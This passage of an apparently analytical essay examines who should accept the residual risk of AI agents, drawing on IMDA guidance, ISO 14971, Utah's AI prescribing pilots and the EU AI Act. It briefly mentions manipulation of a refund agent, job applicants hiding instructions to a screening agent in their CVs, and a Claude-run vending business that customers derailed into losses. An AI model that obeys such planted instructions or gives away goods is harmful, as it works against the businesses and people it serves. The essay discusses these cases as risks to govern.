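The retailer can assess the risk of each type of task separately. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise automation company, did this for its internal IT agent before launch. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic at each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve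 it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments.

The same questions give the retailer a workable arrangement:

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an order | No record changes, but the retailer cannot take back a disclosed address | Agent alone, after an identity check, with sample audits |
| Refunding €50 | A small loss that may be hard to recover | Agent alone, within a daily total |
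| Refunding €5,000 | A substantial loss | Employee approves before payment |
| Deleting an account | Permanent loss of the customer's records | Employee only |

IMDA distinguishes agents that can only read data from those that can change it, but it separately counts access to personal data as a source of risk, so even a read-only agent can pose a risk. Small payments are also hard to classify. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, which would include even the €50 refund, but it also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount.

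That amount can come from a calculation. Darapaneni and colleagues give the cost of delegating work as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* can stand for the share of actions that go ahead without review, *c* for the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* for the baseline expected harm of an unreviewed action. The term β increases the harm per action as more actions go unreviewed. If β is zero, review is worthwhile whenever *h* is greater than *c*.

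Suppose an employee's review costs €3, and the agent would wrongly grant 1 in 500 refunds, counting honest mistakes as well as fraud. The expected loss is €0.10 on a €50 refund and €10 on a €5,000 refund. It equals the cost of a review at €3 × 500 = €1,500, so the retailer should review refunds above that amount. This assumes that the employee catches every error. If she catches only half, the break-even amount doubles to €3,000, and the retailer should consider improving the reviews before reducing their number. IMDA warns that people who approve many requests grow tired and begin to trust the system too much. The May 2026 version of its guidance recommends monitoring how often and how quickly they overrule the agent.

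Fraudsters may also learn the limit, and β can represent this. Reviewing some of the €50 refunds would be worth the cost only if β exceeded 14.5, meaning that the expected harm per refund would rise more than fifteenfold if nobody reviewed any. That is unlikely for isolated requests but less so for an organised group that asks for €50 a thousand times. Capping the daily total deals with this and costs less than reading every request.

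An employee who approves a €5,000 refund judges only that refund, but the executive who sets the approval limit at €1,500 accepts all the wrong refunds below it, most of which no employee will see before the money is paid. Setting the approval tiers is therefore part of accepting the agent's residual risk, and the person with authority to accept that risk should sign for them.

### Singapore's framework

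Singapore's framework gives companies considerable help with this work but does not specify who should sign. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

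The first part of the January version advises a company to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. The second part begins once the company has given the "green light", and tells it to allocate responsibilities. A company could follow this sequence and approve an agent before deciding who should answer for it.

IMDA's sample allocation of duties leaves unclear who accepts residual risk. The leaders who set permitted uses and the approach to risk seem the natural people to accept it, but that group can include both the head of customer service and the board that could overrule her. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a ten-person firm and a bank cannot use the same committee. IMDA could still ask each company to name its signer before launch.

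The framework gives firmer guidance on suppliers. If a contract leaves gaps on matters such as security or performance, IMDA tells the deploying organisation to reconsider whether the agent fits its risk tolerance. So if a supplier will not guarantee its 99% filter, the retailer has a reason to reconsider accepting the risk.

### Who signs in practice

Deloitte's survey reports that decision rights over AI are spread across business units, technology leaders and governance councils, but it gives no figure for who accepts residual risk. The respondents were technology leaders, so the survey leaves out business owners who might have claimed that authority. Only 11% of respondents named legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives. This suggests that these functions may have little influence on technology decisions, though a function can hold a veto without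 being considered critical. Deloitte also has a commercial interest in finding that companies need better governance.

A survey that did ask who signs might record only the official answer. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that documented authority often differs from the authority people exercise, and proposes an untested method for measuring the difference using decision logs, studies of influence within the organisation and structured interviews. In an example Shariff discusses from earlier research, a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. If the payment software lets the treasurer send $5,000 alone, only the treasurer's restraint enforces the written limit.

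The retailer could have the same problem. Its policy might let only the chief operating officer change the refund limit, while the agent's settings page lets any product manager raise it. A manager who raises the limit from €1,500 to €3,000 exposes the company to a risk that nobody with authority has accepted. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* would have the company check written rules, technical permissions and everyday practice against one another. Until the company resolves any conflict between them, nobody can validly accept the change.

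### What insurance leaves the company to accept

Insurance can cover specified losses from the agent's failures, usually above a deductible and up to a limit, but the signer must still accept the rest on the company's behalf. If the retailer's fraud policy has a deductible of €10,000 per incident and none of the 30 successful manipulations costs more than €5,000, the insurer pays for none of them. Insurance is more useful for a rare disaster, such as an attack that makes the agent disclose thousands of customer records.

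Insurers have begun to withdraw some of that protection. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims by other people for injury, property damage and certain other harms. Most current agents are built on generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, to be added to policies that cover directors and professional services. Each insurer decides whether to add such a clause, and some sell separate cover for AI failures, so a company's protection depends on the policies it holds.

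An insurance exclusion returns the cost of harm to the company without changing how often harm occurs. If the retailer's chief operating officer accepted the agent partly because she believed an insurer would pay for a large leak, a new exclusion at renewal removes that reason. The company should therefore review her acceptance at each renewal, even if nobody has changed the agent.

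## The manufacturer's judgement in medical device regulation

Authorizing officials and chief operating officers work for the organisation that runs the system, but in medical device regulation the manufacturer judges residual risk first. It does so against criteria it sets before the test results come in, and for all but the simplest devices an outside body usually checks its work. A hospital that buys an infusion pump therefore does not have to work out whether the pump's failure rate is acceptable in general.

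The manufacturer is well placed to make this judgement because it knows how the device works, can redesign it, and hears about failures from every hospital, while each hospital sees only its own. Setting the criteria early also guards against wishful thinking. A team that has spent three years on a pump and finds 30 failures when it hoped for 10 will be tempted to decide that 30 was always tolerable. If the plan sets a limit of 10, the team has to improve the pump or justify the other 20 in writing.

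The method comes from ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), an edition ISO confirmed in March 2025. The standard covers software as well as hardware, and companies may also apply it to products that are not medical devices, so a company could use it for an AI agent.

### From policy to release

Top management, meaning the people who direct the company or the relevant division, first writes a policy on how to set criteria for acceptable risk. According to *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), the policy must take into account regulations, international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

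A device's risk management plan contains the criteria for accepting its risks and a method for judging all of them together. Companion guidance from ISO (2020) also includes the assignment of responsibilities and authorities in the plan, so the manufacturer decides who holds them.

Staff then identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations that would expose someone to them. They estimate how severe each harm would be and how probable it is. They can split the probability in two, into the chance that the dangerous situation arises (P1) and the chance that it leads to harm (P2). Suppose that of the 30 successful manipulations of the retailer's agent each year, 24 end in wrongful refunds and 6 reveal a customer's address, and that one revealed address in 20 leads to harassment. For each of the 3,000,000 conversations:

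P = P1 × P2 = 6/3,000,000 × 1/20 = 1/10,000,000

That amounts to 0.3 cases of harassment a year, or about one every three years. The distress of the other customers whose addresses leak is more common and less severe, and the manufacturer has to assess it as a separate risk.

If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must try to reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so. The first is safe design, which removes the dangerous situation, for example by making a machine's live parts impossible to touch. The second is protective measures, such as barriers and alarms. The last is information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training. A recent app shows what safe design can mean for AI. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a patient-facing app in which a language model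 handles the conversation but a fixed algorithm calculates the drug dose. A patient who confuses the model therefore cannot change how the app calculates the dose.

The manufacturer verifies that each control is in place and works, checks that it has not created a new risk, and compares the remaining risk with the criteria again. If the risk still does not meet the criteria and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis to decide whether the benefits of using the device outweigh that risk. If the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer must change the design, narrow the intended use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon the device. ISO defines benefit as a good effect on someone's health, on the management of patients or on public health, so the manufacturer's profit does not count.

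After finding each individual risk acceptable, the manufacturer evaluates the overall residual risk. Under the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, it could first compare the overall risk with its criteria and consider benefits only if the risk failed to meet them. The 2019 edition requires the manufacturer to weigh the overall risk against the benefits from the start, in a single evaluation. Van Vroonhoven suggests that a team of experts from several fields could make this judgement, using data on similar devices for comparison.

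Before the device goes on sale, the company reviews whether it has carried out the plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable and whether it is ready to collect reports from users. People "with the appropriate authority" sign the report. Their role resembles the authorizing official's, but they have less discretion because they are confirming that the device has met criteria the company wrote down earlier. An authorizing official may accept a risk that the assessors advised against.

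| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Policy on acceptable risk | Top management |
| Criteria and method in the plan | The manufacturer's staff, within that policy |
| Choice of controls | The manufacturer's staff, in the standard's order |
| Each residual risk, and any benefit-risk analysis | The manufacturer's staff, against the criteria |
| Overall residual risk | The manufacturer, ideally through a mixed team of experts |
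| Review before release | People to whom the manufacturer gives authority to sign |
| Use on a particular patient | Clinician and patient, outside the standard |

Even after signing off on the residual risk, the manufacturer must actively look for information about the device once it is released. It must reopen its assessment if a new hazard appears, the benefits turn out smaller than expected, or a safer alternative reaches the market.

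### European law and FDA review

A manufacturer that chose lax criteria could follow all these steps and still sell a dangerous device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, limits this freedom. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk. They must also inform users of the residual risks, and be able to judge both each residual risk and the overall residual risk acceptable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act largely repeats the wording of the requirement on acceptability.

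According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a Q&A from the British standards body, manufacturers should keep adding risk controls until another one would achieve nothing more or would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. They should therefore continue even after a device meets the company's own criteria for acceptable risk. For example, a second alarm on a pump may save a patient whose nurse missed the first, but if the pump has ten alarms, nurses may start to ignore all of them.

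For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body must also examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation, including the risk management file. Notified bodies are organisations, many of them private companies, designated by national authorities. A notified body can keep a device off the market by refusing a certificate, but it does not accept the risk on the manufacturer's behalf. The manufacturer still declares in its own name that the device complies with the law.

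In the United States, FDA's own staff generally do the reviewing, and how much a manufacturer must prove depends on the route. For a high-risk device that needs premarket approval, FDA makes its own judgement, weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. Most moderate-risk devices go through 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA therefore judges the new device against the risk it tolerated in the older one. A third route, De Novo, serves devices of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor. FDA exempts most of the simplest devices from premarket review.

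FDA's approval can also change who pays for harm. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims that a device with premarket approval was unsafe. An injured patient may be unable to recover damages from the manufacturer for harm from a risk that FDA judged acceptable.

### Whether a warning reduces risk

A manufacturer can print a warning for almost nothing, while a redesign may take a year. If warnings count as reducing risk, a company could bring nearly any risk within its criteria on paper. European standards bodies tried to prevent this in 2012. They reissued the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 with its requirements unchanged, but added annexes listing where it fell short of the EU's device directives, including seven points for the main directive.

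One of these concerned warnings. The directive required manufacturers to make the design safe, then add protection, then inform users of the residual risks. According to the annex, the risks users are told about are those that remain, so telling users does not reduce them. Manufacturers were therefore not to claim any additional risk reduction from information given to users. A company whose plan allowed at most one burn in 100,000 uses could not count a "hot surface" label on the case toward meeting that limit.

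The rule had a sound purpose, because a warning works only if the right person reads, remembers and obeys it. But taken literally, the rule was factually wrong. An instruction to keep patients with pacemakers away from a strong magnet does prevent deaths, and no redesign can remove the hazard because the magnet needs its field to work. An estimate that gives such an instruction no effect overstates the risk and doesn't show how much depends on staff following the instruction.

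The present rules separate two kinds of information. Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid, such as not reusing a single-use needle, and it counts as a risk control. Disclosure of residual risk describes harm that may occur even when everyone uses the device correctly, such as reddened skin after radiotherapy. It helps people decide whether to use the device but does not make it safer. The 2017 Regulation puts warnings and training third in its order of risk controls and separately requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. Van Vroonhoven, who works for the device maker Philips, finds no remaining difference in content between the Regulation's risk management requirements and those of the 2019 standard.

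Manufacturers may therefore count a warning as a risk control again, but only after the better options, and they must verify that it works. A company that expects a label to halve burns needs evidence that the label changes how people behave. By this test, a general-purpose agent's standing notice that it can make mistakes looks more like disclosure than a risk control.

### What clinicians and patients accept

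The ISO standard does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular procedure. Its introduction leaves some of these decisions to a qualified medical practitioner who knows the patient's state of health, or to the patient's own opinion. The manufacturer judges whether an implant's infection rate is acceptable across everyone who might receive it, while a surgeon judges whether it is acceptable for an 80-year-old man with diabetes. The patient may decide to live with the pain instead.

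A patient's consent covers only the risks they know about in the treatment they agreed to, so it does not cover a hazard the manufacturer found and left out of the documentation, or a batch that left the factory contaminated. Patients have no means of checking the manufacturer's tests, and a signed consent form does not normally excuse the maker of a defective implant.

Patients also depend on the doctor to pass on what the manufacturer disclosed. In most US states, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or devices can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom courts call the learned intermediary. This makes sense if a doctor reads the warning and knows the patient, but there is no such doctor when an AI writes the prescription itself.

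### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The app photographs the patient's face, takes a medical history and scores the severity of the acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI may treat only mild to moderate acne and that other cases go to a doctor. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes three stages, based on the company's account.

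| Stage | What physicians do | Who accepts the risk of one prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | The physicians, with the patient's consent |
| Up to 500 patients | One reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly | Nolla, with the patient's consent |
| Later patients | One checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Nolla, with the patient's consent |

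In the first stage the physicians have full acceptance authority, because either of them can refuse the prescription. Nolla is still responsible for the whole system, but both physicians must miss a mistake before it reaches the patient. Authority over individual prescriptions moves away from the physicians at the start of the second stage. A physician still reads every file, but by then the patient may have been using the cream for several days. The physician can stop the treatment and report a pattern of errors, but cannot refuse a risk that the patient has already run. In the third stage, most patients' files may never reach a physician.

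Like a manufacturer's plan, the pilot has criteria that Nolla published at the outset. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If no serious event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With no events among 500 patients, that limit is about 0.6%. And if the AI later wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians would disagree with 5% of them, reviewing a 10% sample would catch on average 5 of those 50. A disagreement need not mean that the AI harmed anyone, however, and these thresholds may well be good enough for acne, which Nolla calls well understood and low risk, though they would be reckless for a blood thinner.

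Utah can keep the pilot from advancing, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the state's licensing division and Nolla also signed, states that it is not an endorsement or approval of Nolla's use of AI. The state has relaxed certain rules so that Nolla may take the risk, and it leaves the decision to Nolla. The agreement makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A patient's consent therefore covers the cream's known side effects but does not release Nolla from responsibility for a bad prescription.

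An earlier Utah pilot raised the question of whether anyone else should have had a say. In January 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) notes that these include antidepressants and anticlotting agents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, but this requirement did not bring in the state's medical board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the complaint. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that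 they strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the Doctronic pilot's safeguards meaningful, citing physicians' review of the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Sunil reports that several experts do not object to AI prescribing but want standards comparable to those for doctors. FDA might have supplied such a standard, but it does not oversee the pilot, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The group quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article arguing that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". If FDA agreed, Doctronic would probably have to defend its judgement of the remaining risk to federal reviewers as well as to the state that invited it.

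### Cost, updates and self-judgement

Outside review is expensive. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA's standard fee was $540,783 for a premarket approval application and $24,335 for a 510(k), and companies usually spend far more on the testing behind an application. These costs may lead a small firm to abandon a useful product. Regulators reply that they ask less of simpler devices, and that one thorough assessment by the manufacturer costs society less than a separate one by every hospital. The argument for a single assessment applies to agents only if customers use them in much the same way.

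Review is also slow, which matters more for software than for hip implants. A manufacturer may need a new review before making a significant change, and the developer of an AI model may release several versions in the meantime. FDA addresses this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress expressly authorised in December 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how each could affect benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The ordinary rules still apply to any change outside the plan.

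This applies the idea of setting criteria early to later releases as well as the first. A plan for the retailer's agent might allow a new model only if it stops at least 99% of manipulation attempts in a fixed test. The new version, which stops only 98%, should then never reach customers. The test has to be large enough to show the difference. In 100 attempts, the old version would fail about once and the new one about twice, which could easily be chance. In 3,000 attempts, they would fail about 30 and 60 times. Such a plan works less well if a supplier replaces the whole model and cannot say what else has changed, because the manufacturer can hardly describe that modification in advance.

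The objection that manufacturers judge themselves is harder to answer, since they also choose and pay their notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheaper industrial silicone until the authorities stopped it in 2010. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system throughout. The company had deceived its inspectors, so better criteria for acceptable risk would not have helped. The 2017 Regulation now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, which makes such fraud riskier, but manufacturers still pay their notified bodies. Manufacturers do not choose FDA's reviewers, although the agency also collects fees from the industry.

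The rules also apply only to medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on the use its manufacturer intends. According to Steptoe, FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. Many people use general chatbots for that purpose. In January 2026 FDA also relaxed key requirements for clinical decision support software. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) calls for more safety research in response. When a product falls outside the rules, its maker may still judge the residual risk carefully, but nobody checks that judgement.

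### What the retailer would have to do

The retailer would first have to decide who the manufacturer is. ISO's definition covers anyone responsible for a product's design who makes it available under their own name, even if another company built it. It also covers anyone who modifies a product or changes its intended use and then offers it under their own name. A retailer that buys an agent meant for answering questions, connects it to the refund system and puts its own brand on the chat window looks very much like a manufacturer. It could use the supplier's test results, but it would have to judge the residual risk itself.

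Before testing, the board would write its policy and the project team would set limits, say 40 wrongful refunds and 2 revealed addresses a year. With 24 wrongful refunds and 6 revealed addresses, the agent would meet only the refund limit. The team would first have to look for a safer design, and could not fix the problem with a notice asking customers to respect each other's privacy. For example, the agent could never display an address and only confirm whether the one a customer types is correct. An impostor could then test guesses, so the team would also need to limit the number of attempts. If these changes reduced revealed addresses to 1 a year, the address risk would be within the limit.

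Under the European rule the team could not stop at 24 refunds either, if a further control would reduce the risk without doing customers more harm than good. Paying only after the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel would prevent many false claims, but honest customers would wait days longer for their money, and the team would have to weigh that delay against the fraud. When evaluating overall residual risk, it could count faster service as a benefit, but not the wages the retailer saves.

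The chief operating officer could sign the final report if the agent met the limits. She would have less discretion than an authorizing official, and an outside reviewer could stop her. No notified body exists for retail refund agents, so the retailer would have to hire a reviewer and give it a contractual right to block the launch. The retailer would also have to tell customers what risk remained. A notice in the chat window would reach people who use the agent, but not a customer who has never opened the chat and whose address an impostor is trying to confirm.

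## What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act applies much of the medical device model to AI in other fields. The provider, which is the company that markets a high-risk AI system under its own name, must manage the system's risks and take responsibility for any that remain. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. The retailer could find no notified body for a refund agent, but most providers of high-risk AI will not need one because the Act lets them check their own systems.

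### Which agents the rules cover

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. Answering shoppers and paying refunds are not on the list, so the retailer's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk. Its provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, but the Act does not require anyone to judge its residual risk.

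Suppose the retailer uses a second agent, bought from a software firm, to read 20,000 job applications a year and reject the weaker ones. The Act treats this agent as high-risk because Annex III includes the filtering of job applications. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, as this agent does when it evaluates applicants.

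General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, assess an agentic system as a whole, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting applicant screening among components that each look harmless. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Many cases will remain doubtful. The same paper cites a 2023 exercise by the AppliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

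The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A system lawfully on the market before the duties for its category start can stay there without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. A screening agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore be on sale a year later without anyone having judged its residual risk under the Act. Developers often replace the models behind their agents, which may end the exemption quickly, but the amending regulation does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

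In its draft, which covers only classification, the Commission promises further guidelines on the duties themselves. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published in June by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification.

### Who judges the residual risk

The main rule on residual risk is in Article 9. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider's measures must be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The wording does not specify who makes this judgment, and the Article sets no threshold for acceptable risk.

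The structure of the Act shows that the provider judges whether residual risk is acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 9. Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and these tests must take place before the system goes on sale, when there may be no deployer. The Article treats deployers as people the provider should inform and perhaps train. Under Article 47, the provider draws up a declaration that the system complies with the requirements and thereby assumes responsibility for that compliance.

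No regulator has to approve the screening agent before it is sold. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances, and within Annex III these concern biometric systems. The firm that sells the agent can therefore set its criteria, test the agent, find the remaining risk acceptable and start selling. The medical device rules would normally require an assessment by a notified body between the last two steps.

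A regulator can later disagree with a company's decision to accept a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 82 also lets the authority demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. How often authorities will use these powers depends partly on how many staff they have. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, had 125 employees in late 2025, and that a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national authority.

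The Act assigns the judgement about residual risk to a company but is less specific about who within the company should make it. Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, and the declaration of conformity must give the name and function of the person who signs it. The signer somewhat resembles NIST's authorizing official. But the declaration covers every requirement for high-risk systems, from record-keeping to cybersecurity, and a compliance manager with no power to stop the launch could sign it. A careful provider would use its Article 17 documents to name someone who can reject the residual risk.

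### What Article 9 leaves out

Article 9(3) limits the whole Article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. Such a limit makes sense because a provider cannot stop a customer from ignoring its instructions, but it fits badly with a duty to judge residual risk. A risk that nobody can reasonably reduce will remain after the provider has applied every control. Taken literally, Article 9(3) removes that risk from the assessment, so the provider could call the overall residual risk acceptable without counting it.

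The reference to technical information limits this result. If the firm tells the retailer that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications, the retailer can send those applications to a recruiter. The information then reduces the risk, which brings it back within the Article. This is the better reading, because the literal one would favour a provider whose product had the faults that were hardest to fix. However, it covers only risks the provider understands well enough to describe.

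Gardhouse and colleagues object that the limit arguably leaves out harm from emergent behaviour and from interactions providers did not foresee. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending business. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. They think the researchers could not have anticipated the methods customers used to derail it.

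Whether such a risk is foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the exact trick that won the PlayStation, but any shopkeeper can predict that people will try to get things for free, and a cap on discounts works against tricks no one has thought of. The objection is stronger when harm arises from interactions between systems. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that learned to keep margins high together. A provider that tested its own algorithm in isolation might have found nothing wrong.

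Article 9 has two smaller limits that matter for the screening agent. It covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it protects an applicant from discrimination but does not protect the retailer from hiring a poor cashier. It also requires acceptable residual risk for measures that address risks from the system's intended purpose, but puts risks from foreseeable misuse in a separate clause. The provider should still have to count applicants who hide an instruction to the agent in their CVs, although it might cite the separate clause to argue otherwise. Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks identified under both clauses, and the overall residual risk would be incomplete without misuse.

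### What counts as acceptable

Lawyers disagree about how much a provider must do before it may call a risk acceptable. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's original proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that this was unworkable if read strictly. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which required the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Reasonableness would let a provider weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it, much as a court does in a negligence case. They also wanted guidance or involvement from regulators and a say for the people affected, since deciding what risk is acceptable depends on values as well as measurements.

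The final text leaves out Parliament's "reasonably" and requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", so it matches neither version exactly. British safety law offers a compromise by requiring companies to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. They must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

These tests can give very different results. Suppose the screening agent wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year. A second model that rereads every rejected application would cost €50,000 a year and prevent 40 of these errors. Adding nine more models would cost another €1,000,000 and prevent 50 more errors.

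€50,000 / 40 = €1,250 per error prevented

€1,000,000 / 50 = €20,000 per error prevented

If the provider values each wrongful rejection at €1,000, a test that weighs costs and benefits equally requires neither safeguard. "As low as reasonably practicable" requires the second model, because €1,250 is not grossly disproportionate to €1,000, but not the other nine. A test of technical feasibility alone requires all ten. The €1,000 is the weakest part of the calculation. When the agent rejects an applicant because of her age or ethnic origin, it violates a fundamental right, and it is far from obvious that the provider may put a price on that, or that it should be the one to choose the price.

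Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, so technical feasibility is not the only consideration. On the most natural reading, feasibility and acceptability are separate tests. Feasibility determines how much work the provider must do, with some allowance for absurd expense. Acceptability determines whether the provider may sell the result, so one that has done everything feasible may still be barred from selling its system.

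The draft European standard on AI risk management lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), to their members in May. According to the summary in *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 takes the same approach for medical devices.

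DIN scheduled its public enquiry on the draft for 11 September to 11 November 2026. To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result at this stage could skip the formal vote. In that case, the committee would deal with the comments in the next version, so critics who want a threshold may have to wait until then.

If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A provider with lenient criteria could benefit from that presumption, though an authority could try to show that the criteria were indefensible. Gardhouse and colleagues add that most members of the committee drafting these standards come from industry.

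### What deployers must do

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. The Commission's original proposal also required the provider to communicate the residual risks, and Parliament wanted the provider to explain why it had accepted them. The final Article 9 contains neither duty. The retailer should learn from the instructions when the screening agent tends to fail, but it has no express right to learn why the software firm considered 200 wrongful rejections tolerable.

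The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties. The retailer must use the agent according to the instructions, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must make sure that any input data it controls suit the agent's purpose, and tell applicants that it is using the agent to make or assist decisions about them. It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

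Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight is meant especially for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so overseers deal with residual risk every day. They have authority over particular outputs and over whether the system keeps running. A recruiter can overturn one wrongful rejection, but the Act does not authorize her to decide that the other 199 are acceptable.

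The EU AI Act seems to require deployers to implement the human oversight measures that the provider specifies, even complex ones. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly require this for complex measures, which seems too pessimistic. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 preserves their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That phrase makes little sense unless deployers have to implement those measures.

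The paper is more persuasive on Article 14, which assumes that a person can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. If the screening agent sends 500 rejection emails overnight, stopping it in the morning will do little good. The retailer could hold all rejections for a day so that a recruiter can check them, since hiring is seldom urgent, but the same delay would make an agent that blocks cyberattacks useless. The paper also criticizes the Act for requiring so little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools, permissions and environment and may have the greatest control over it.

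### Whether a deployer can accept a risk

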